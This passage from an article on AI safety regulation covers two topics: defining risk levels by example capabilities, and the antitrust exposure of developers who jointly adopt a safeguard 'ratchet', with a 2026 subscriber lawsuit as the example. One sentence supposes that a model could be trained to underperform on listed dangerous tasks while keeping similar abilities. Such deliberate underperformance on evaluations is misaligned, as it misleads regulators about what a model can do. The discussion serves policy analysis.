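Common definitions would make this easier. Ayobami suggests that regulators define each risk level by example capabilities, and place a model in that level if it has any of them or one equally serious. He compares this with US bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios they used to test their own finances. Congress changed this in 2010, and the Federal Reserve began giving all of them the same scenarios.

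Standard definitions would leave developers less room to rename a danger, but regulators would have to keep the examples up to date. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the listed tasks but keep similar abilities that are not on the list.

### Antitrust

A ratchet that covered only one company could put it at a disadvantage, so developers might want to adopt one together. In the United States, doing so could expose them to claims that they had illegally agreed not to compete.

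The subscribers' lawsuit of 18 September 2026 shows how such a claim might look. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had agreed the same day. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated an unlawful slowdown largely through these statements. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

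According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

If the courts accepted this distinction, the legal risk would depend more on who adopted the ratchet than on what it required. A developer that wrote a waiting period into its own framework would face little risk. A statutory floor would also be fairly safe, because Congress would impose it. The greatest risk would come from a private agreement in which rivals promised never to weaken their safeguards, or jointly decided how large a bond each should post. An independent reviewer used by several companies would need to avoid sharing one company's plans with another, so that they could not use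 it to coordinate release dates.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely to win easy support. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.
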